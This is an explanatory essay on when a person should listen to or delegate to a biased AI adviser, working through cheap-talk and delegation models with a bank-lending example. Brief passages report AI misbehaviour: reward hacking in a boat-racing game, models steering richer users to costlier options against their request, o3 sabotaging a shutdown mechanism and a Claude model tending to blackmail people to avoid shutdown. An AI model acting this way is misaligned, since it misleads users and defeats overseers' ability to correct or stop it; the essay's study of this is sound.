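# Listening to an AI adviser or delegating to it when its advice cannot be verified

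## The problem of advice that cannot be checked

A person with the right to make a decision often knows less about it than someone she can ask. She can listen to the better informed party and then decide, or she can delegate the decision. Economists and political scientists have modelled this choice since the early 1980s. They call the person with the right to decide the principal and the better informed party the agent, or the adviser if its job is to recommend. They had human advisers in mind, such as loan officers and division managers. Many advisers are now AI systems, and the principal is whoever has to approve their recommendations.

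Suppose a company asks a bank for a $1 million loan. An AI tool has analyzed the company's accounts, bank statements and several years of correspondence, and has drafted a memo recommending a loan of $600,000. The bank's credit manager has twenty minutes to review the memo. Redoing the analysis would take her a week, and the bank bought the tool to save that week. Her position is becoming common. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes tools that score borrowers and draft loan memos before any banker sees the request, often at banks that have not updated their rules. Some regulators doubt that her signature offers much protection. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board think retaining overall accountability matters more.

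In the theory, the state is the fact that determines the best decision. Here it is the share of the requested $1 million that the bank ought to lend, given everything in the file. The tool has this information and the manager does not. The bias, written b, is the distance between the decision the adviser wants and the one the principal would want if she knew the state. Suppose the vendor tuned the tool on the records of lenders who earned fees on volume, so that it favours loans $100,000 larger than the bank would choose. The memo is cheap talk because writing "$600,000" takes no more effort than writing "$500,000", the figure binds nobody, and the manager cannot verify it. Delegation would mean letting the tool set the amount and committing not to reverse it. The commitment is part of the definition because a manager who overrules the tool whenever a figure looks odd to her is still making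 the decision herself.

How much the manager has to rely on talk depends on the kind of information behind the memo. Liberti and Petersen (2018), in *Information*, use loans to explain the difference between hard and soft information. A record that a borrower paid its bills on time is hard information because it is easy to store and pass on, and it means the same thing to everyone who receives it. A loan officer's judgement that the borrower is honest is soft because it rests on many observations and the officer's own standards, and no outsider can confirm it. A bank can score honesty from one to five, but the score stays soft until everyone means the same thing by a three. This matters for AI advice, which tends to contain many numbers. The payment history quoted in the memo is hard information that the manager can look up. The recommended $600,000 is also a number, but it sums up a judgement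 that she can't reconstruct.

Economists usually model verifiable and unverifiable information separately. When information is verifiable, the adviser can keep quiet but cannot lie, whereas in cheap talk, where it is unverifiable, the adviser can lie freely without direct penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats these as the two ends of a continuum, and most real advice mixes them. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to start from the cheap-talk end for AI advisers. A language model writes its advice after it has seen the résumé, product listing or database record, and it cannot commit beforehand to a reporting policy that outsiders could verify.

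Hard information, such as test results, can support a decision when there is too much material to check by reading. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner merged an AI-written change of just over a million lines into Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript. The change translated the whole program from the programming language Zig into Rust, and no one was going to reread it line by line. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), much of the confidence in the change came from Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million separate checks and does not depend on the language Bun is written in. The results also do not depend on what the code's author wants. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, the maker of the AI model that did the work, confirmed by hand that the tests were running and had not been skipped. Even so, the rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed.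 Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For instance, an expression inside an assertion runs in every build of a Zig program, while the Rust counterpart drops it from the release build. For anything the tests did not cover, Sumner was relying on the AI and on other copies of it that he had set to review the work.

### The model

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, gave economists their standard account of advice that nobody can verify. A better informed sender transmits a message, and a receiver then takes an action that determines how well both of them do. The version in most common use, which Hasani Balyani and colleagues adopt with a language model as the sender, fits in three lines:

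- The state ω is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.
- The principal chooses an action a, and her loss is (a − ω)².
- The adviser's loss is (a − ω − b)².

Only the adviser sees ω, but both sides know b and the distribution of the state. In the loan case, ω = 0.5 means that the bank ought to lend half of what the company asked for. The tool's lean of $100,000 makes b = 0.1, so the tool's payoff is highest at 0.6. (The model lets actions exceed 1, as if the bank could lend more than the request.) Because the distance is squared, a miss twice as large produces four times the loss, and lending too much is as bad as lending too little by the same amount. A real bank would object to the second assumption, but economists keep it because it simplifies the arithmetic.

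If the manager has no memo and always picks the same action a, her expected loss is (a − 1/2)² + 1/12. The first term is the loss from aiming at the wrong place, and she can remove it by choosing 1/2. The second is the variance of the state, about 0.083, and she cannot remove it without advice. If she always lent 30 per cent, she would lose 0.123. On a request for a million dollars, a loss of 0.083 corresponds to a typical error of about $290,000. Advice is useful to her to the extent that it reduces her expected loss below 0.083.

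The value of the advice depends on what the adviser chooses to write, which depends on what the principal will do with it. Economists resolve this circularity with the idea of an equilibrium. The adviser has a rule for what to write in each state, and the principal has a rule for what to do after each message. The two rules form an equilibrium if neither side could do better by changing its own rule while the other kept its rule. Under squared losses, the principal's best response to a message is to choose the average of all the states in which the adviser would have sent it.

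Truthful reporting fails the test. Suppose the true state is 0.4, the tool's bias is 0.1, and the manager takes every figure at face value. Reporting the truth gets the tool 0.4, but reporting 0.5 gets it 0.5, which is exactly its target, so truth-telling was not its best rule. If the manager catches on and subtracts 0.1 from every figure, the tool does better by reporting 0.6. If she then subtracts 0.2, it reports 0.7, and so on without end. Whatever discount she settles on, the tool does better by inflating its figures further.

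Whatever the bias, it is a stable outcome for the manager to ignore every memo and lend half while the tool writes memos that carry no information. The tool can't influence her, so it has no reason to write anything more informative, and she is right to ignore memos that tell her nothing. Economists call this babbling, and it leaves her with the full 0.083. A 2024 lecture on cheap talk from MIT OpenCourseWare notes that when the two sides' interests are directly opposed, no equilibrium is better than babbling for either side, and that curiosity about the cases between full agreement and full opposition prompted the 1982 model.

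The adviser doesn't gain from this either. Whenever the principal responds sensibly to what she reads, the adviser's expected loss equals hers plus b². With b = 0.1, the tool's expected loss under babbling is 0.093. Both would be better off on average if more information got through, but in each particular case the tool would gain by misreporting the figure. Delegation removes the reason to misreport, since the tool makes the decision itself, but the bank then gets the tool's preferred loan every time. Whether the bank loses less by delegating or by listening depends on b.

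### Whether an AI system has aims of its own

All of this assumes that the adviser has goals of its own. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) themselves question whether that is true of software in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. Employers have to give human agents incentives because those agents have their own goals, but an AI system gets its goal from its designer. The system and its designer would therefore seem to have the same interests, leaving the system no reason to act strategically.

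Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a designer never manages to give an AI system the goal she has in mind. She gives it a stated reward, the quantity that training pushes the system to increase, and this reward leaves things out for much the same reasons that contracts between people do. Nobody can foresee every circumstance, spelling them all out would take too much effort, and some of what matters can't be measured. In one well-known case, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle endlessly through the point-scoring targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call this kind of mismatch "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

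They then separate two kinds of system. A weakly strategic system is one whose stated reward differs from what people want. It takes actions that score well on its own reward even where that lowers the value to the human, and the human does the converse. Nothing more exotic is involved, and existing systems qualify. A strongly strategic system could rewrite its own reward, alter its hardware or manipulate people to protect its goal. (For this second kind they also bring in a distinction from the economics of organisations, between the right to decide and effective control over what happens.)

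Even a weakly strategic tool gives the credit manager a problem. A positive b requires only a gap between what the training rewarded and what the bank wants, not scheming. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) measured such a gap while explicitly assuming neither intentions nor a utility function. In the study, 13 AI models recommended flights, health insurance and doctoral programmes to invented users who made identical requests but differed in wealth. Eight of the models systematically steered the richer users to more expensive options. For flights, the difference reached $198, with Claude Opus 4.8. This may be harmless when the request is neutral, since a wealthy traveller might well prefer the better seat. But some of the models kept steering even when the user had asked for the cheapest option, which is harder to excuse. In one run, a model read three emails about the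 user's finances and recommended a $601 business-class ticket, although the user had asked for the most affordable fare and a $91 ticket was on the list.

That is good evidence of bias, but weaker evidence for the other half of the cheap-talk model, in which the adviser chooses its words according to how the listener will react. A tool could lean towards large loans and report its biased figure without considering the manager's response, and she could then easily correct its advice once she knew the bias. Researchers who model AI systems as economic agents disagree about how much to assume. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) requires only hidden information and conflicting goals. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) goes further and assumes that an AI agent maximises its payment minus its costs, but concedes that this partly conflates the agent with the company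 that provides it. That may not be so bad for a product that a vendor sells to a bank, since the vendor's interests are one likely source of b. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) instead models the system as simply executing its instructions, with no utility and no strategic choices. Such a system will still give biased advice if its instructions misstate what the client wants, though it will not exaggerate to influence the client's decision.

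Seven years after the first paper, Hadfield and Koh (2025) were still cautious in *An Economy of AI Agents* about treating AI systems as textbook agents. Several experiments had found that language models chose as if they maximised a consistent utility function, but other work disputed whether their preferences were stable at all. Hadfield and Koh write that AI agents are optimisers, but "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They also report behaviour that people had only speculated about in 2018, when discussing strongly strategic systems. In tests, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down, and a Claude model tended to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down.

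### How far the economics carries over

Even if the AI adviser counts as an agent, results about human agents may not apply to it. The economist Robin Hanson thinks they do. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* Hanson argues that economists have studied agency failures at length and have not found that smarter agents cause worse ones, all else equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, who are as smart as an agent can be, yet the resulting losses are modest. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers, where it is far from obvious that the child does worse by picking abler ones.

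The models behind Hanson's argument assume that the principal is perfectly rational too, so they reveal very little about a principal who, like a child monarch, reasons less well than the agent. Critics of the argument searched the literature and asked contract theorists for models of that situation, and found two papers. They also warn that each principal-agent model describes one tightly specified relationship, that a small change in its assumptions can reverse its conclusion, and that a result from one setting is a poor guide to the next. Most of the models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, which excludes the case that worries many people about advanced AI, where the system does something nobody had thought of. Most also assume that a court will enforce the contract.

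The last complaint does not apply to the cheap-talk model, which involves no contract or wage, but the others apply fully. The manager lacks only one number that the tool has. She knows b, knows how the state is distributed, and correctly works out what each message implies, so the model includes no difference in intelligence. A real manager may not know b. If the bias is 0.4 and she takes every figure at face value, she loses 0.16 on average, nearly twice what she would lose by ignoring the memo and always lending half.

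## How much a biased adviser can credibly say

Even a manager who knows that b is 0.1 can't recover the exact state from the memo. She can still learn something from it, because her goal and the tool's are both better served when stronger companies get larger loans. Without that overlap, talk would be useless. *Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007) gives the example of a job applicant who wants the highest possible wage whatever her ability. If some statement raised the wage, every applicant would make it, so employers would learn nothing from it. The lending tool's target, by contrast, depends on the company's strength. When a company deserves $100,000, the target is $200,000, and a loan of $650,000 would overshoot it badly.

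### Why the messages are coarse

The tool cannot credibly report exact figures, because if the manager believed them, it would gain by adding 0.1 to each. Nor can it credibly use two messages that lead to nearly the same loan, since it would often send the higher one when the lower one was true. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the sender divides the range of states into intervals and reports, in effect, only which interval contains the true state. The memo may still name a precise sum, because the limit is on how many different loans the memos can lead to.

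Suppose there are two kinds of memo, "small" for states below some cut-off t and "large" for states above it. The manager responds with the average state in each case, so she lends t/2 after "small" and (1 + t)/2 after "large". The cut-off has to be the state in which the tool is indifferent between the two. If it did better with "large" at t, it would also do better with "large" just below t, and "small" would no longer mean what the manager takes it to mean. At t the tool's target is t + b, and since overshooting costs as much as undershooting, indifference puts that target halfway between the two loans:

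t + b = (1 + 2t)/4, which gives t = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1 the cut-off is 0.3, and the manager lends 0.15 after "small" and 0.65 after "large". At the cut-off the tool's target is 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either loan. Below the cut-off the target is closer to 0.15, and above it the target is closer to 0.65, so the tool never gains by sending the wrong message. For example, if the state is 0.2, the target is 0.3, and "small" leads to the closer loan.

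The manager's loss is the variance that remains after she reads the memo. A "small" memo arrives with probability 0.3 and leaves a variance of 0.3²/12, or 0.0075. A "large" memo arrives with probability 0.7 and leaves 0.7²/12, or 0.0408. The weighted average is 0.0308, about three times the 0.01 she would lose by letting the tool decide. This corresponds to a typical error of about $176,000, compared with $290,000 without the memo. Most of the remaining loss comes from the "large" memos. The manager learns a good deal when a tool that leans towards big loans recommends a small one, because the recommendation runs against the lean.

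With more than two intervals, the halfway condition holds at every boundary. For three neighbouring cut-offs it reads

t₂ + b = (t₁ + 2t₂ + t₃)/4, or, rearranged, t₃ − t₂ = (t₂ − t₁) + 4b.

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length L, the lengths add up to NL + 2bN(N − 1), and that total must equal 1. L has to be positive, so N intervals are possible only if

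2bN(N − 1) < 1.

At b = 0.1 the left side is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so two is the maximum. An interval contributes its length cubed, divided by 12, to the manager's loss, and the sum over all N intervals is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The 1/(12N²) is what she would lose with N equal intervals, and the rest is the price of their being unequal.

A small bias causes a large loss of information. For b = 0.01, a bias of $10,000 on a $1 million request, Hasani Balyani and colleagues calculate that seven intervals are possible, with the lowest about $23,000 wide and the highest $263,000. The manager's typical error is then about $57,000, nearly six times the bias.

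Once b reaches 1/4, a single memo can convey nothing. Two intervals need a cut-off, 1/2 − 2b, that is above zero, and at b = 1/4 it falls to zero. For a company that deserves no loan, the tool's target is then 0.25. This is as far from 0 as it is from the 0.5 that an uninformed manager would lend, so a truthful memo would bring the loan no closer to the target. For any stronger company, the target is higher. The manager therefore cannot believe a "small" memo, and her average squared error is back at 0.083.

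### Which equilibrium to expect

The two-interval outcome is the best the manager can get from one memo at b = 0.1, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. Babbling is still an equilibrium, and Sobel points out that it would be one even if the two sides wanted the same thing. There is an equilibrium for every number of intervals from one to the maximum, so at b = 0.01 there are seven.

Economists usually take the most informative equilibrium as the benchmark. Crawford and Sobel argued for this because, before the adviser learns the state, both sides expect to do better with more intervals. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, do not find this argument compelling, because an adviser who already knows the state may prefer less communication. For example, if the state is 0.4, the tool wants the manager to lend 0.5. A manager who ignores the memo will lend that amount,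 but in the two-interval equilibrium the manager lends 0.65.

Chen and colleagues propose a different test, which they call "no incentive to separate". Suppose an adviser who has seen the lowest state, zero, could prove it. An equilibrium passes if the adviser would not want to. At b = 0.1, the adviser's target in that state is 0.1. Under babbling it gets 0.5, so it would rather prove the state and get 0, which is closer to its target. With two intervals it gets 0.15, which is closer still, so it would not want to prove the state. Chen and colleagues show that in this model only the most informative equilibrium passes.

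The formal support for the test comes from two small changes to the game. Either lying slightly lowers the adviser's payoff, or there is a small chance that the adviser is honest and the reader credulous. As either change shrinks towards zero, the equilibria that remain in the limit all pass the test, provided that higher messages go with higher states. The first change is plausible for language models, since developers train them partly for honesty.

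Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, reach the same benchmark from the assumption that both sides share an ordering of messages, so that a bigger figure never means a smaller loan. If each side then keeps adjusting to the other's last rule, they end up at the most informative equilibrium. The adviser also exaggerates. Suppose the memo has to name one of ten round sums, from $100,000 to $1 million. With b = 0.1 the tool would end up using only the top two: $900,000 would lead the manager to lend $150,000, and $1 million would lead her to lend $650,000. Neither figure fools her, and neither tells her much. (The language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues put in the adviser's role revealed far more than this.)

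### Mediators and longer conversations

The bank could also place a neutral mediator between the tool and the manager. The tool would report privately to the mediator, who would recommend an action that the manager could ignore. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) showed in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that, for a bias b of up to 1/2, the lowest loss any mediator can achieve is b(1 − b)/3. At b = 0.1 that is 0.030, compared with 0.0308 for a single memo.

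A mediator who only passes on or censors the tool's report doesn't help, because the tool could have done the same itself. The mediator has to add noise to improve on direct talk. Under one of the optimal rules that Goltsman and colleagues describe, at b = 0.1, the mediator recommends 0.10 if the reported state is below 0.04, 0.18 if it is between 0.04 and 0.32, and 0.66 if it is higher. But in about one case in 126, chosen at random, the mediator ignores the report and recommends 0.10.

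Without those random cases, the scheme would fail. The manager would know that a recommendation of 0.10 came only from states below 0.04, so she would lend 0.02, and the tool would overstate those companies to get 0.18. With the random cases, a few much stronger companies receive the same recommendation, which raises the average state among its recipients to exactly 0.10. The manager is then willing to follow the recommendation, and the tool cannot do better than report the truth.

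In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) had already proposed this kind of scheme, using an unreliable channel that sometimes replaces the adviser's message with a random one. They trace the idea to an example by the economist Roger Myerson in which the adviser writes by carrier pigeon and only half the pigeons arrive. The adviser sends a pigeon in only one of two possible states. If none arrives, the receiver cannot tell whether it was lost or never sent, and this doubt allows communication that would be impossible with a reliable messenger.

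| Bias b | Most intervals in one memo | Loss with one memo | Loss with the best mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 | 0.0128 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 | 0.0245 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

When the bias is small, the gain from mediation is hardly worth having. For the credit manager, it reduces the typical error by about $2,000, and the bank would have to explain to some strong companies why it had cut their loans at random. Mediation helps more at larger biases, including some at which a single memo conveys no information, but it stops helping at b = 1/2.

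Goltsman and colleagues show that, for biases up to 1/8, two rounds of conversation can do as well as the mediator, using a scheme devised by the economists Krishna and Morgan. At b = 0.1, the tool first says whether the state is above 0.2. If it is not, the manager lends 0.1. If it is, the two sides hold a lottery that neither can rig. With probability 4/9, the conversation ends there and she lends 0.6. Otherwise, the tool also reports whether the state is above 0.4, and she lends 0.7 if it is and 0.3 if it is not.

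The lottery deters the tool from overstating weak companies. At a state of 0.2, its target is 0.3. If it reports a low state, it misses by 0.2 for certain, while if it reports a high one, it has a 5/9 chance of getting exactly 0.3 and a 4/9 chance of missing by 0.3. The expected squared miss is 0.04 either way, and for any weaker company the honest report is better. Conversation also extends the range of biases at which talk has some use, though in 2009 Goltsman and colleagues knew of no informative conversation, however long, for b above 1/√8, or about 0.35.

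A manager may learn more by asking for a comparison. Sobel's survey reports Chakraborty and Harbaugh's finding that, under certain conditions, an adviser that knows about several matters can credibly report which of two quantities is larger, even when it could not credibly report the size of either. A tool that overrates every loan applicant might still rank two similar applicants truthfully, because it could overstate one only by understating the other.

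### An adviser that commits in advance

In all these cases the tool chooses its report after it has seen the file. In what economists call Bayesian persuasion, the sender instead commits beforehand to a rule for what it will reveal, and the receiver knows the rule. In the loan model, the tool's expected loss would then equal the manager's plus b², so the same rule is best for both. Goltsman and colleagues note that this rule is to report the truth. The manager's loss would fall from 0.0308 to zero and the tool's from 0.0408 to 0.01.

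This favorable result depends on the payoffs. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies a misaligned AI that can commit but whose aim doesn't vary with the facts. The state is a string of n bits. A person guesses every bit and scores a point for each correct guess, while the AI scores a point whenever the person guesses 1, right or wrong. For example, each bit could represent whether a loan applicant is creditworthy (1) or not (0), and the AI could be a tool whose training rewarded approvals.

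If a single applicant has a 30 per cent chance of being creditworthy, a manager with no advice refuses the application and is right 70 per cent of the time. The AI gets the most approvals by recommending every creditworthy applicant and three in seven of the others. A recommended applicant is then creditworthy with probability one half, just enough for the manager to approve. She now approves 60 per cent of the time, twice as often as she would if the AI revealed the truth. She is still right 70 per cent of the time, so she gains nothing from the advice. Yachbes and Tardos prove that the same holds for any number of applicants whose prospects are independent.

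When the bits are correlated, the person can gain, because a message about one applicant also carries information about others and the AI can't always tune every recommendation to one half. Yachbes and Tardos show that if she would get R₀ bits right on average without help, she can get at most (n + R₀)/2 right with it, so the AI's help closes at most half the gap between her unaided score and a perfect score of n. Since she gets at least half the bits right unaided, her score can rise by at most 50 per cent.

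The proof starts from a trade-off between her correct guesses and the guesses of 1 that the AI wants from her. Their expected total can't exceed n plus the expected number of true 1s, so the more often the AI gets her to guess 1, the lower the limit on her correct guesses. The AI can always get a certain number of 1 guesses by showing her the real string next to a decoy drawn from the same distribution, without revealing which is which. Wherever either string has a 1, the chance of a true 1 is at least one half, so she guesses 1. An AI using its best rule must get at least as many 1 guesses as this, which puts a ceiling on her score.

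Yachbes and Tardos do not know whether the upper bound can be reached. In their best example, she gets 3.1 of six bits right unaided and 3.9 with the AI, an improvement of about 26 per cent. The bound is also generous to her, because it is calculated as if the AI, when several rules are equally good for it, uses the one that helps her most. She also has to know the rule, which a credit manager could learn only from a long record of the tool's recommendations and what the borrowers turned out to deserve.

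## When handing over the decision does better than listening

If the lending tool has a bias of $100,000 and the credit manager reads its memos but sets the loans herself, her typical error is about $176,000. If she lets the tool set them, every loan is $100,000 too large. Dessein (2002) generalized this comparison in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showing that a principal does better by delegating to a better informed agent than by listening to him, as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

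A tool in control picks ω + b in every state, so the bank's loss is b². The loss from talk with N intervals is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. Adding intervals reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest when N² = 1/(2b), where each term is roughly b/6, and the largest number of intervals the bias allows is always close to this value of N. So the manager loses about b/3 by listening when b is small, and she never loses less than b(1 − b)/3 for any b. Halving a small bias roughly halves her loss from listening, but it cuts the loss from delegating by three quarters.

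| Bias b | Loss from listening | Loss from delegating | Typical error, listening | Typical error, delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | $57,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | $126,000 | $50,000 |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | $176,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | $247,000 | $200,000 |
| 0.27 | 0.0833 | 0.0729 | $289,000 | $270,000 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | $289,000 | $300,000 |

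In this example, delegation does better than listening whenever a memo can convey any information. The delegation loss b² is smaller than b(1 − b)/3 as long as b is below 1/4, and at 1/4 the memos stop carrying information. Delegating still beats lending half every time until b² reaches 1/12, at a bias of about 0.289. Above that, she should decide alone. Delegation is always best for the tool's own objective, since it reduces the tool's loss to zero.

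Even in this model, talk can beat delegation if there is a neutral mediator and the bias b is greater than 1/4. The manager's loss is b(1 − b)/3 with the best mediator and b² with delegation. At b = 0.27, these losses are 0.0657 and 0.0729.

Whether the manager should delegate depends on how large the tool's bias is relative to her uncertainty. Suppose both sides already know from the payment history that a company deserves between 40 and 60 per cent of its request. If the manager lends half, her typical error is only $58,000, so she gains nothing from a tool that overshoots by $100,000. She might therefore keep control of loans to familiar borrowers but let the same tool decide on loans to unfamiliar ones. Foerster and Habermacher (2025) similarly say that a decision maker often delegates to avoid losing information, but may keep authority and accept noisy advice when the two sides want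 very different things.

Squaring the errors favours delegation because it gives extra weight to the large misses that talk occasionally produces. An early version of the paper, Dessein (2000), lists the principal's risk aversion as one of the factors that determine the benefit of delegation. But delegation still does better if the bank cares only about the average size of the miss. The tool would divide the states at the same cut-offs, and at b = 0.1 the average miss would be $145,000 with talk and $100,000 with delegation. The gap closes as b rises and disappears at 1/4, where delegation and lending half every time both miss by $250,000 on average.

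### Why the principal must not take the decision back

This works only if the manager leaves the tool's decisions alone, but on any single loan she has a reason to change them. Suppose the bank delegates but lets her correct the amount before it pays out. If the tool sets $500,000, she can work out from its known bias that the company should get $400,000. Cutting the loan to that amount reduces her loss by 0.01. But once the tool adjusts for such cuts, it sets $600,000, the spiral of inflation and discounting resumes, and her loss rises back to 0.0308.

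The argument for delegating holds only if the adviser responds to being corrected. Delegating to a tool that never adjusts its figures would be a mistake, since the manager could subtract the bias. The problem could still return if the vendor retunes the product when lenders start trimming its figures.

Inside an organisation, a promise not to interfere is hard to enforce. Dessein and Holden (2021) model hierarchies in which contracts can fix neither decisions nor their delegation, and people enjoy making decisions for its own sake. Superiors who lack information may keep decisions they ought to pass down, and this problem is worst at the top of the hierarchy.

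A weaker promise can sometimes do as well. Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013) consider a principal who keeps the decision and can commit only to ruling out some of her options. Suppose b = 0.2 and the manager binds herself to lend either $290,000 or $710,000. The tool will then report "small" if the company deserves less than $300,000 and "large" otherwise. She is willing to follow each report because the amount it points to is the closer of the two to what the company deserves on average, given that report.

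Both amounts are larger than she would choose if she were free, which would be $150,000 after "small" and $650,000 after "large". That concession makes the tool more forthcoming. With unrestricted talk it would say "small" only for companies that deserve less than $100,000. Her loss is 0.0392, a little better than the 0.04 from delegating and much better than the 0.0608 from ordinary talk. (A bank can also delegate and limit the amounts open to the tool, which is a different restriction.)

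### Vetoes and intermediaries

A bank that is nervous about delegating might let the tool set the loan but keep the right to refuse it. Dessein found that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal, here the bank, worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is surprising, since the bank would use the veto only when refusing the loan looked better than accepting it.

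Suppose that b = 0.1 and that the manager can refuse a loan but cannot change its size. If the tool always proposed its target, she would refuse any proposal under $200,000, because the company would deserve less than $100,000 and lending nothing would be the smaller mistake. So the tool inflates its proposals for weak companies so that she will approve them. In one equilibrium, companies that deserve less than $100,000 get nothing. For companies that deserve between $100,000 and $300,000, the tool always proposes $400,000, which she is just willing to approve. Stronger companies get the tool's target.

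The manager's loss is 0.016, compared with 0.01 without a veto. She gains on the weakest companies but loses more on the next group up, where the threat of refusal has destroyed information. She still does much better than by reading memos and setting the amounts herself. A right to refuse would be worth having if the conflict were extreme. At b = 0.6, for example, her loss would be 0.36 if she delegated and only 0.333 if she refused every applicant.

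Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication*, disputes how general the result is. In that model, the agent may have a project that is not worth doing and would carry it out if nobody could stop him. A veto can deter him from proposing it. If such projects are common enough, a veto beats delegation whatever the size of the conflict. Which model fits depends on what goes wrong without oversight. A veto does harm if the tool's loans would all be somewhat too large, but it may be the better rule if the tool would sometimes lend to a shell company.

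The default, meaning what happens after a refusal, also matters. Mylovanov (2004) proved that a principal who can choose the default can use a veto to bring about any outcome compatible with the agent's incentives, without paying him. But she must also leave herself almost no formal control over his decisions, so a veto that works this well is close to delegation. In the loan example, the manager found the default of lending nothing attractive for weak companies, and the tool distorted its proposals for exactly those companies.

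Dessein also found cases where the principal should hand the decision to an intermediary, who listens to the adviser and then decides. Suppose b = 0.25, so the credit manager learns nothing from the tool's memos. She passes the decision to a regional lender who favours loans $125,000 larger than the bank would like. The tool's bias relative to the regional lender is only 0.125, so he can believe two kinds of memo, with a cut-off at 0.25. He lends $250,000 after "small" and $750,000 after "large". The bank's loss is 0.0521, compared with 0.0625 if the tool decided and 0.0833 if the manager did.

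In this example, an intermediary can help only if the tool's bias is above 1/6. Below that, the information lost when the tool advises him outweighs the benefit of his milder bias, and the bank should delegate directly to the tool. If the bank does use an intermediary, it has to let his decisions stand, for the same reason it would have to let the tool's decisions stand.

An intermediary can be useful without the right to decide. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a minister keeps the decision and hears a junior official only through a senior one, who is biased in the opposite direction. The senior official garbles some of the information, which makes the junior more willing to be truthful. The paper concludes that communication through a hierarchy can beat delegation, which reverses Dessein's ranking. With losses and states as in the loan model, that could happen only at biases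 above 1/4, because below that the loss exceeds delegation's b² even with an ideal mediator.

### When the ranking can reverse

In Dessein's main model, the agent's bias is the same in every state, and the principal knows how large it is. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, point out that when the conflict depends on something only the adviser knows, talk can become more informative, and either listening or delegating can do better. Dessein also discusses this case later in the 2002 paper.

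Listening can do better than delegating when the conflict concerns something the manager can simply decline. For example, a tool might agree with the bank about the size of every loan but add an expensive insurance policy to each one if it had control. It has no reason to misstate the size, since the manager will not buy the insurance whatever the memo recommends. She therefore gets all the information by listening, while delegating would give her the same information and the unwanted policy.

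The two sides may also disagree about the facts instead of the goal. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) studies a principal and an agent who start with different beliefs, where the principal can choose which agent to hire. Listening then works as well as delegating, because she always finds it best to follow the recommendation of the agent she picked. Part of the reason is a result from the economist Bengt Holmström, that listening to an agent is equivalent to restricting what he may choose. The principal gains nothing by restricting him if she has already hired someone with the beliefs she wanted.

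Another assumption is that the adviser knows everything relevant. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof cite work by Agastya, Bag and Chakraborty (2014) in which the adviser observes only one of two dimensions of the state, and cheap talk sometimes beats delegation. The adviser's ignorance alone can't explain this reversal. If the right loan also depended on an independent factor that neither the tool nor the manager could see, then with squared losses the variance of that factor would add the same amount to her loss whether she listened or delegated, and delegation would still do better. A gap in a tool's data is therefore not enough to rule out delegating to it.

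The adviser's honesty is a more promising reason for the manager to keep the decision. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, the manager can learn more when lying makes the adviser worse off, which may make listening more attractive relative to delegating. In the extreme case, where the adviser never lies, the manager gets its information without its bias.

### What people do in the laboratory

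Experimenters have repeatedly found that people reveal more than the cheap-talk model predicts (surveyed in Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017). In an experiment by Cai and Wang, the state was one of five odd numbers from 1 to 9, and in the case of most interest the bias was so large that messages should have conveyed nothing. Senders told the truth and receivers believed them more often than the model predicts. Receivers did not benefit, and average payoffs were close to the equilibrium level, because receivers lost about as much from believing too readily as they gained from the extra honesty. Extra honesty is therefore weak evidence that listening helps the listener, unless the experiment also measures what the listener earns.

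In Lai and Lim's (2012) experiment, *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, an uninformed principal chose whether to delegate fully to an informed agent or keep the decision and hear a message from the agent. Dominguez Martinez and Sloof (2016) describe the experiment's two games in *Communication versus (Restricted) Delegation*. In one game, the agent's favourite of four actions was the principal's least favourite in both possible states, but they agreed about the other three. This is a simple version of the insurance case. Principals almost always kept the decision, and agents told them the truth.

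The other game dropped the harmful action and changed the agent's payoffs, so that the two sides agreed in one state and disagreed in the other. The agent then had a reason to always claim that the state was the one where they agreed, so his message should have been worthless and the principal should have delegated. Significantly more principals delegated than kept the decision, but a fair number kept it, and some agents revealed information. Lai and Lim explain this with a "level-k" model, in which people differ in how many steps ahead they reason. The principals who kept the decision expected an agent who was not fully strategic, and actual play was consistent with that expectation.

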